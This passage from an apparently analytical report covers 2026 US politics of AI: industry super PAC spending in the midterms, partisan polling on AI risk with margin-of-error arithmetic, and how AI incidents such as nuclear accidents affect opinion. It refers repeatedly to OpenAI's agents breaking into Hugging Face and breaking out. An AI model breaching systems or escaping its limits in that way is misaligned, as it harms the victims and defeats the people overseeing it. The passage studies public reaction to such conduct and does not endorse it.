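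The groups' overall records are just as hard to interpret. Of the 48 candidates for Congress whom Leading the Future backed, 41 (85 per cent) had won and two were still waiting for a result when NDTV Profit published its report. Public First won 10 of its 17 races (59 per cent). Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. A group can raise its success rate by backing people who would have won anyway, and may do so more to earn the winners' gratitude than to change results.

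Leading the Future's support does not guarantee that candidates will adopt its donors' positions. Donalds favoured state AI regulation that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". The group also supported Obernolte in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. He and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, though that bill would also have overridden some state laws, as the group wants.

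The donors came under pressure too. After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. In mid-October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the group.

The AI groups supported both parties, but some of their donors strongly favored Republicans in their other giving. Miller and colleagues estimate that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the whole election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans. Donations may therefore have aligned the AI industry with the Republican Party more than the AI groups' own lists of candidates suggest.

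### Whether the advertisements mentioned AI incidents

None of these reports on the spending describes an advertisement about an AI incident. This is only indirect evidence that the groups ran none, since reporters had little reason to list what the advertisements left out, but the timing supports it. HR NEWS cites an analysis by the Intercept which found that the two largest networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Foushee's primary was in March and Bores's was in June. The groups had therefore spent much of their money before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, the year's most famous incident, on 16 July.

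On 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, Leading the Future announced a $2 million advertising campaign for Republican Senate candidates in states such as Louisiana and South Carolina. In a statement about the campaign, the group's strategist Zac Moffatt talked about leading the world in AI and protecting workers and families. Democratic candidates who campaigned against the technology industry mostly talked about data centres, which voters could see being built.

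Build American AI's online messages were about China. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED in May that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. Lorenz learned of the campaign because the agency running it tried to recruit her, and an employee there told her that the goal was to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, by a critic of the group, recounts this and how Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them and posted violent images.

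If the connection is sound, someone with links to the industry's campaign was covertly making people worried about AI look dangerous, as politicians do openly when they label them as a group. That would be better evidence of a coordinated media operation than anything Sacks has offered about Coxon. But the accounts' owners may have acted without instructions. When Johnston found that a contractor for Build American AI was using AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics, Leading the Future said it had not known and had ended the relationship.

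### The position after the midterms

Democrats won a majority in the House on 3 November. Casar said the new majority must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey predicted so many subpoenas for technology executives that they would "need to plant new forests" for the paper. Jon Ossoff, who won his Senate race in Georgia decisively, said in his victory speech that tech titans "build bunkers" while warning that their own creation risks human extinction. Like Bannon, he attacked the people giving the warnings without saying the warnings were false.

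The new House also includes Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. They will find it harder to pass a federal AI law. Trump can veto any bill that Congress passes, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election. Because of the 60-vote requirement, a group that wants to prevent regulation needs far fewer supporters in Congress than a group that wants to pass it.

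A House majority can investigate without the agreement of the Senate or the president. Its committees could demand companies' internal records of an incident, which outsiders have so far seen mostly under conditions the companies set. If Democrats used that power mainly to embarrass executives who donate to Republicans, the hearings would deepen the party divide. Republican voters might find the results easier to believe if Hawley and others ran parallel inquiries in the Senate.

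### A comparison with Britain

In Britain, the dispute has been more between the government and members of Parliament than between the main parties. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, set up the institute now called AISI in 2023. The Labour government that replaced his in 2024 kept it, so neither party can treat AI safety as the other's idea.

Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. On 14 September, the day of Trump's posts, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee has members from several parties and both houses, but such committees try to agree, and British parties have not yet had to vote on a bill that would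 cost the AI industry much.

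## How far the public has divided by party

President Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026 showed that leading politicians disagreed about AI. Polls suggest that voters had started to divide by party before then. Republicans were more worried than Democrats until 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 Democrats were more worried on most questions. The gap between the parties ranged from zero to 30 points, depending on the question.

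### How Democrats became the more worried party

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). A negative gap means Republicans were more concerned than Democrats. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

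| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 points |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 points |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 points |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 points |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 points |

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported the near-tie of 2025. Republican concern had been falling since 2023 while Democratic concern kept rising, and another year's figures suggest that the near-tie was the point where Democratic concern overtook Republican concern rather than a consensus.

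Most of the change came from the ends of the political spectrum. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Moderates' views in both parties did not change significantly. Committed partisans tend to follow politics closely, so this is roughly what we would expect if voters were following politicians. But they also have the strongest feelings about Trump and technology billionaires, which could have changed their views on AI even if no politician had mentioned it.

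The parties also switched places in their expectations about jobs, almost entirely because Democrats became more pessimistic. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, the Democratic share rose to 75 per cent, while the Republican share was 68 per cent.

Pew's main question measures people's general mood about AI, and someone can be pessimistic about chatbots in schools without expecting a catastrophe. The parties initially held similar views on catastrophic risk. In an August 2023 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

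Regulation is different, because Democrats already favoured it more than Republicans did. In a May 2023 YouGov poll, included in Voice of the People's poll collection *Artificial Intelligence*, 79 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI heavily or somewhat. Two polls from April 2025 found wider gaps. The University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether the government should regulate AI "strictly", and Quinnipiac University asked whether the government was doing enough.

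### The polls side by side

Several more polls from 2026 report answers by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). YouGov (2026) polled Americans for *The Economist* in late May. In June the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulating AI and so has a stake in the answers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

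On 14 September, Trump posted that he was breaking the "hoax". Politico's poll ran from 13 to 15 September, so some people answered before his posts and some after. Public First, a London research firm (not the American campaign group with a similar name), surveyed 2,064 adults for the poll. It grouped them by their 2024 vote instead of by party (Blaze News, 2026). Another online poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), began the day after the posts.

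Three more polls followed within weeks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the *Economist* poll of 18 to 21 September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises a survey of 2,140 adults conducted later that month by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. The table's figures on data centres are from a Quinnipiac poll described in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

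| Date | Pollster and sample | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 1,001 registered voters | AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| April 2025 | University of Massachusetts Amherst | Government should "strictly" regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| April 2025 | Quinnipiac | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 83% | 57% | 26 |
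| February–March 2026 | Annenberg, 1,330 citizens | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov, adults | AI is advancing "too quickly" | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| 10–11 June 2026 | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | Prefer mandatory safety standards to no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico, 2,064 adults, by 2024 vote | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
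| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico, same sample | AI development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| 15–16 September 2026 | *Trump and AI*, 1,007 likely voters | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov, adults | AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | AI is developing "too fast" | 76% | 54% | 22 |
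| Late September 2026 | Quinnipiac, voters | Oppose an AI data centre in own community | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| October 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, adults | "High risk" of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| October 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, adults | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |

The table as a whole does not support the conclusion that Trump's posts split the country, although the last five rows alone would. The second-widest gap dates from April 2025, and the mid-September polls include the narrowest.

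### How large a gap has to be

Some of these gaps could be due to chance in who answered. Suppose a poll reaches 350 supporters of each party, which is typical of a poll of about 1,000 people, and opinion within each party is evenly split. The standard error of each party's figure, which measures how far it tends to differ from the true value, is the square root of 0.25 ÷ 350, or 2.7 points. The gap combines the errors of both figures, so its standard error is 3.8 points. Pollsters usually quote a margin of 1.96 standard errors, which covers chance variation 95 per cent of the time. The margin for the gap is therefore about 7 points.

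A change in the partisan gap from one poll to the next is calculated from four figures, two from each poll, and has a margin of error of about 10 points. If the gap is 6 points in one poll of this size and 15 in the next, the actual gap may not have changed.

Few pollsters publish a margin of error for each party, but Fox News (2026) does. In its September poll, the margin was 2.5 points for the whole sample, 4 for each party and 7 for independents, which makes the margin for the gap between the parties nearly 6. News reports usually quote only the margin for the whole sample, so a gap can look more certain than it is. In a larger sample with 2,500 supporters of each party, roughly what Pew's 2025 survey would provide, the margins shrink to about 3 points for a gap and 4 for a change in that gap, so the reversal in Pew's figures is very unlikely to be due to chance.

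Weighting increases a poll's margin of error. Pollsters give extra weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, which corrects the balance of the sample but makes the result depend more on a few people. A simple random sample of 1,007 people has a margin of 3.1 points, while the AI Policy Institute reports 4.2 points for its weighted sample of that size.

The institute's survey is too small to support its heading that partisan differences are "negligible". On its main safety questions, the parties were at most six points apart. For example, 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But the survey included only about 339 Republicans, so even for answers this lopsided, the margin of error on the gap is about 7 points after weighting. The true difference could be zero, or it could be 10 points or more. The more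 useful result is that large majorities in both parties agreed with the institute's statements, though people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements that pollsters read to them.

No formula covers the errors that come from how a pollster finds its respondents. The AI Policy Institute used panels that people volunteer to join, and found older voters far more worried than younger ones. In its polling, 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, against 41 per cent of those under 35. AP-NORC and Ipsos recruit their panels at random and found roughly the opposite. In the Ipsos poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Different questions and events over the summer may explain some of the difference. But young people who volunteer for online surveys may also like technology more than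 other young people do. Because polls using different kinds of panel gave roughly opposite results on which generation is more worried, a difference of a few points between parties deserves some caution.

### Belief in the risk

The answer options a pollster offers can create or remove a gap. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In Pew's survey 37 per cent did, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll asked people to choose between good and bad, and 42 per cent said AI was good for society. In all five surveys, more Americans were negative than positive.

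The gap between Harris and Trump voters on Politico's question about whether AI will destroy humanity also depends on which answers are counted. In each group, 17 per cent thought it almost certainly would. Another 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters saw a significant risk, and 29 and 27 per cent saw a moderate one. The gap is therefore zero among those who were almost certain, 9 points when significant risk is included, and 11 points when moderate risk is added.

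| Thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 0 points |
| At least significant | 43% | 34% | 9 points |
| At least moderate | 72% | 61% | 11 points |

Blaze News took the first row as a sign that the two sides were closer than its readers might think. They were close, but they tied only on the most pessimistic answer, which few people on either side chose. In October, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans told Ipsos there was a high risk of extinction. That 16-point gap may mean that the parties had moved apart in the intervening weeks, or equally that people choose "high risk" more readily than "almost certainly".

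How far the parties differ depends more on the type of risk than on how extreme it is. Majorities in both parties told Ipsos they saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and of AI eliminating many jobs. On economic inequality, 66 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk, compared with 36 per cent of Republicans, a wider gap than on extinction. Democrats have worried more than Republicans about inequality for decades, and many people probably answered from their general views on inequality.

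In much of the table, the parties differ more on questions that touch older political disputes. The widest gaps are on regulation and data centres, which touch older arguments about the size of government and the environment. The gap runs the other way when a question touches an older Republican concern. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported export controls on AI. Keeping AI under human control was not an older political issue, and AP-NORC found that similar shares of the two parties considered it highly important. YouGov's question about "very serious" risks fits the pattern less well, because it mentioned no older issue and still produced a gap of 24 points.

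CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that their views did not closely follow party lines. YouGov also ran the *Economist* poll, which found a wide partisan division within the same week. The contrast is hard to explain except by differences in the questions.

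### Willingness to slow down

A voter can believe that AI is dangerous and still oppose a pause, for instance because China might not pause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Politico interpreted its poll as showing that Trump's voters in particular valued staying ahead of other countries. In AP-NORC's poll, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to call economic growth and competition with China highly important (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

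Politico's figures suggest that China is only part of the explanation. Among Trump voters, 61 per cent saw at least a moderate risk to humanity and 44 per cent wanted a pause, a drop of 17 points. Among Harris voters, the drop was 14 points, from 72 to 58. If fear of China were the main reason the two groups differed, the drop would probably be much larger among Trump voters than among Harris voters. Most of the difference over pausing seems to come from how large each group thought the risk was. This is rough arithmetic, because some people may want a pause for other reasons, such as jobs.

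### Distrust of companies and of parties

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac's survey of late September, found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This is weak evidence of whether they believe in the risk, since people may distrust Sam Altman because they think he is hiding the danger or because they think he is inventing it. Politicians of both parties have encouraged the distrust. JD Vance called the companies' appeals for regulation a possible Trojan horse, and Jon Ossoff mocked their bunkers. A Democrat and a Republican could therefore both distrust the companies while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

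Polls also differed on which party Americans trusted more on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Republicans led narrowly in a mid-September *New York Times*/Siena poll. Two weeks later, Democrats led by 42 to 29 per cent in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Trump's posts may not explain the swing, because AP-NORC's poll, from the same part of September as Quinnipiac's, found that only 23 per cent trusted Democrats more and 21 per cent Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither. AP-NORC reported "neither" as a separate answer, whereas Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. Perhaps many of Quinnipiac's respondents had thought little about the issue and named the party they already planned to vote for.

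### Whether party cues caused the gap

The case that voters were following their leaders looks strongest on the pace of AI, where the polls show the pattern a successful party cue would produce. In YouGov's poll of late May, the parties were 5 points apart on whether AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll after the "hoax" posts, they were 22 points apart, because the Republican figure was 12 points lower and the Democratic one 5 points higher. The overall figure was almost the same, at 65 per cent in the first poll and 64 per cent in the second.

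A change of pollster might also produce this pattern. About 12 per cent of YouGov's respondents did not choose any of the three speeds, whereas nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll did, and people who are unsure may follow their party when they have to choose. YouGov's own figures had moved from 71 to 65 per cent within three weeks in May, on a similar question. Polls on local data centres are hard to compare for the same reason. The partisan gap in opposition was 12 points in YouGov's poll and 30 in Quinnipiac's, but 52 per cent of Republicans were opposed in the first poll and 55 per cent in the second, so Republicans had not moved towards the president's position. To measure the effect of the posts, one pollster would have had to ask the same question just before and just after them.

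Most of the evidence on timing suggests that the posts were not the main cause. Pew had found Democrats more concerned than Republicans by June, and the gap on regulation was already about 25 points a year before that. Earlier cues could still have played a part. Trump repealed Biden's order on AI in January 2025 and spent the next year and a half telling his supporters that America had to build faster. But Republican concern started to fall before he returned to office, and was 4 points lower in 2024 than in 2023.

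Republicans had also not fully adopted Trump's position on AI. *Trump and AI* found that 77 per cent of Republicans approved of his work as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy and 42 per cent were unsure about it. Nearly three-quarters of Republicans put safety before innovation, though more thought Trump's priority was innovation (42 per cent) than safety (28 per cent). Either they disagreed with him or they had not compared his view with their own.

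Some 86 per cent of Democrats disapproved of the president's AI policy, and only 10 per cent were unsure. His signals may have done more to push Democrats away than to bring Republicans along. Pew's latest figures fit this idea. Between 2025 and 2026, concern about AI rose by 5 points among Democrats and fell by just 1 point among Republicans. The partisan gap over global warming also opened at first mainly because Democrats became more convinced.

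Feelings about Trump probably explain a good part of the gap on regulation, because many of the questions ask people to judge the government he leads. A Democrat who tells Annenberg that the government has done too little is partly giving an opinion of the president. Pew found something similar in March 2025. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Dislike of regulation alone would not explain this difference, because people who simply disliked regulation would have distrusted both.

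Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than him on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was far wider than the gap on any question about AI itself, but it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

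### Jobs, education and the use of AI

The parties also differ in who belongs to them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50 per cent of employed Democrats were worried about losing work or hours to AI, against 32 per cent of employed Republicans. If Democrats more often do the office work that language models are good at, they have more reason to worry, regardless of what politicians say. Education could matter in the same way, since graduates hold many of those jobs.

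Neither occupation nor education alone can explain why the gap reversed. It moved by 21 points between 2021 and 2026, and people do not change jobs or earn degrees nearly that fast. But AI did change that quickly. An accountant who had no reason to fear it in 2021 may have had one by 2026, while a roofer's position was much the same. Comparing Democrats and Republicans who do the same job would test whether occupation explains the gap. If Democratic accountants were far more worried than Republican ones, occupation could not be the reason.

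People who use AI and find it helpful may also worry less. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent of Republicans thought AI was good for them personally, while 55 per cent of Democrats thought it was bad for them. Republicans may have benefited more from AI, but people who already like a technology are also more willing to try it and to report good results. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent in the year to March 2026, but Pew's measure of concern rose slightly over roughly the same period.

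### What an experiment could show

Polls cannot easily separate all these causes, because people who hear a Democratic senator warn about AI also dislike Trump and may work in offices. An experiment can separate them if it shows people the same statement about AI, randomly attributed to Trump, to a leading Democrat or to nobody. The groups would be alike in their jobs, education and opinion of the president, and only the name would differ.

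YouGov's poll of late May asked people whether they agreed with five statements adapted from Pope Leo XIV and prominent figures in AI, without revealing who had made them. Americans agreed with the pope's statements at similar rates whether or not they liked him. If YouGov had named him to a random half of the sample, it could have measured how much his name raised or lowered agreement. Among all respondents, only 22 per cent agreed with the statement from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone will die.

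Britain is another possible comparison, because its main parties have not taken opposite sides on AI safety. If Labour and Conservative supporters grew apart on AI as fast as Democrats and Republicans, the cause would have to be something both countries share, such as the effect of AI on office jobs. If they did not, it would seem more likely that party leaders caused the American split.

### What the midterms added

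Exit polls found opposition to data centres in both parties. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters and that big majorities opposed having one in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed data centres but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

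*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reported a post-election survey by Cygnal, the Republican polling firm run by Brent Buchanan, in which AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. This gives a very different impression from the previous finding, but the two are compatible, because a voter can call five things major factors and still have voted because of the price of groceries. A Republican pollster also has some reason to play down an issue that helped Democrats. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

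Voters were much more united when they could decide on data centres without choosing a party. Mills notes that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This is good evidence that opposition to the AI industry crosses party lines, but not that fear of AI does. Quinnipiac's analyst described concerns that included noise and electricity, and someone can object to both while agreeing with Trump that robots will not take over.

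## What reports of AI failures do to public opinion

In the first days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a poll showed no increase in the share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too quickly. Concern may have risen in September 2026, but by then people had also heard about a researcher's resignation, the companies' own calls for a slowdown and the president's "hoax" posts. The longer record of accidents with older technologies suggests that one failure can change opinion a great deal but often doesn't.

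### When an event moves opinion and policy

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" in the 1980s for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) made the idea easier to test by defining a potential focusing event without reference to its effect on the agenda. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, so officials and companies have little chance to prepare an explanation.

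Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that many of them changed little. Much depended on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Hurricanes often do more damage, but few organised groups pressed Congress for better preparation, so hurricanes mostly led to relief money.

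Groups that like the existing policy try instead to make the event look small. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, opponents of nuclear power said, correctly, that it proved a reactor could melt down. The industry replied, also correctly, that the containment building had held.

The Hugging Face breach only partly fits Birkland's definition. It was unusual and suggested that worse could happen, but the direct victim was a company, and the facts came out over six weeks. Policymakers also paid attention well before the public did. Two members of Congress proposed a bill the day after OpenAI's first statement, while most participants in one set of focus groups that summer had never heard of the breach. An event like this can affect legislation without changing public opinion much, especially when campaigners already have proposals to offer.

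### Nuclear power after three accidents

The best-known American series of polls on nuclear accidents comes from CBS News, which at first polled jointly with the *New York Times*. The pollsters asked whether people approved of building more nuclear power plants.

| Date of poll | Most recent accident | Approved of more plants |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | | 69% |
| April 1979 | Three Mile Island, days earlier | 46% |
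| 1986 | Chernobyl, that year | 34% |
| July 2008 | Chernobyl, 22 years earlier | 57% |
| March 2011 | Fukushima, days earlier | 43% |

Approval of nuclear power was 23 points lower just after Three Mile Island than in 1977, although the accident killed nobody at the time. It was lower still after Chernobyl, then recovered to 57 per cent by 2008. However, the polls used for comparison were taken 21 months before Three Mile Island and nearly three years before Fukushima, so some of each fall may have happened before the accident.

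Gallup asked Americans in early March 2011, days before the Fukushima accident, whether they favoured nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity, and 57 per cent did. A year later the figure was again 57 per cent. Any fall had therefore disappeared within twelve months, at least on this question, which is milder than one about building new plants. Support then fell slowly to 44 per cent by 2016 without another major accident. That decline was larger than any lasting effect of Fukushima on Gallup's figures, and by 2025 support had risen to 61 per cent.

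Reactions also differed between countries. WIN-Gallup International, a polling network unrelated to Gallup, surveyed 47 countries in the weeks after Fukushima. Overall, 57 per cent said they had favoured nuclear energy before the accident and 49 per cent still did. In Japan the figures were 62 and 39 per cent. People were recalling their earlier opinions, which is less reliable than asking them before and after the accident, but Japan's drop is too large to dismiss as bad memory.

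The countries differed more in policy. Germany shut eight reactors in 2011 and set a date for closing the rest. Italians had voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and did so again, this time with 94 per cent voting against it. The United States kept its reactors running. Germany had a Green party and a large anti-nuclear movement that had campaigned for decades, which is consistent with Birkland's theory.

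Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that public responses to AI resemble those to nuclear energy, where views on regulation shift strongly in response to perceived risks and salient events. The comparison is reasonable, but people have much more direct experience of AI than of nuclear reactors. Someone who uses a chatbot every day without trouble has personal evidence suggesting that it is harmless.

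### The polls before and after the summer of 2026

A fair test of whether an incident changed public opinion requires the same pollster to ask the same question shortly before and after it. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare.

The most relevant long series is from YouGov, which asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In the spring of 2023, 46 per cent of the 20,810 American adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned. The share fell to 43 per cent that November, according to YouGov (2023), and to 36 per cent at the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. By June 2025 it was back at 43 per cent.

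In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared the latest answers with those of 2023. Concern had risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, so the national figure must also have risen unless moderates became much less worried. But a three-year comparison cannot show that the rise happened in the last three months. The series had also moved by 7 to 10 points in both directions before, without an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

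Other series help show what was normal before the summer. In late June, about two weeks before the agents began to break out, Pew Research Center (2026) asked its main question for the fifth time in the same words. YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) asked people to choose words to describe their feelings about AI. Fox News asked registered voters how worried they were about AI, and Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate it.

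Two useful polls followed the breach. YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,559 people on 25–27 July, four days after OpenAI's first statement, and asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, a question it had also asked in late May. In September, Reuters and Ipsos repeated a question about AI's effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the results.

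| Pollster and answer counted | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (summer 2023) | +14 |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% (summer 2023) | 52% (June 2026) | 0 |
| YouGov: "concerned" about advances in AI | 47% (March 2025) | 47% (spring 2026) | 0 |
| Fox News: extremely or very worried | 56% (late 2023) | 63% (December 2025) | +7 |
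| Quinnipiac: government not doing enough | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | +5 |
| YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 65% (late May 2026) | 63% (late July 2026) | −2 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |

In the table, only YouGov's question about pace has readings from shortly before and shortly after the breach. The later reading is slightly lower, mostly because of a fall among Republicans, so the partisan gap on this question had begun to widen seven weeks before Trump's posts. The Reuters/Ipsos figures start in August, when the breach was already public, so they don't show the first reaction to the news. They may reflect the effect of September's warnings or of the fuller reports on the breach from late August.

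### How large a change has to be

Two polls can differ by several points even when nobody has changed their mind. In a random sample of 1,000 people who are evenly split, the standard error is 1.6 points. The difference between two such polls has a standard error of 2.2 points and a margin of error of 4.4, so a change of 4 points or less could easily be chance.

Weighting widens a poll's margin of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its survey, which multiplies the margin by the square root of that number, making it about 29 per cent wider. Two polls of 1,000 people with the same design effect would have to differ by nearly 6 points for the difference to exceed the margin of error.

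By this standard, the 7-point rise that Fox News found over two years is probably real, but the 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people may not be. That poll's figure was the highest since the series began in March, but every series has a highest reading, even when opinion is stable. YouGov states a margin of error of 3.3 points for its July poll. If the May poll's margin was similar, the margin for the change between them is 4.7 points, and the true change could be between a fall of nearly 7 points and a rise of nearly 3. The breach may have raised concern a little, but a jump like the one after Three Mile Island would have shown up in these polls.

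The choice of starting point can also create an apparent trend. July looks like an 8-point fall from the 71 per cent in YouGov's early May poll, which Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered. But a January Fox News poll, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the share at 59 per cent, and Labow reports 64 per cent in AP-NORC's September poll. Comparing those two would suggest a 5-point rise after the summer's incidents, but neither that comparison nor the one between May and July is a good one.

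Annenberg could provide a better test, because it interviewed largely the same people in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. Reinterviewing the same people reduces chance variation in the results, since a change can't come from drawing a more anxious sample. The second round ended two days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. A third round would show which of these people changed their minds afterwards.

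### What else happened at the same time

Even a large rise in September would be hard to attribute to AI incidents. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, Amodei published his essay on the 12th and Trump replied on the 14th, all before the Reuters/Ipsos poll ended on the 20th. Candidates were also arguing about data centres, with an election seven weeks away.

People seem to have noticed the warnings more than the Hugging Face breach. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, while most participants in the summer's focus groups had not heard of the breach. The two groups are not comparable, and more Americans had probably heard of the breach by September. But if most people had missed it, it could have had little effect on public opinion.

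Americans were worried about AI's effect on jobs long before July. The share who told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. Gallup found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, 11 points more than a year earlier. In a poll that RealClearPolling covered in February, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI and 21 per cent named job losses.

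The largest jump in the table is Pew's 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022, and by the summer researchers and executives had signed two open letters about the dangers of AI. No AI disaster preceded the jump. ChatGPT and the letters apparently changed public opinion more than any AI failure has since.

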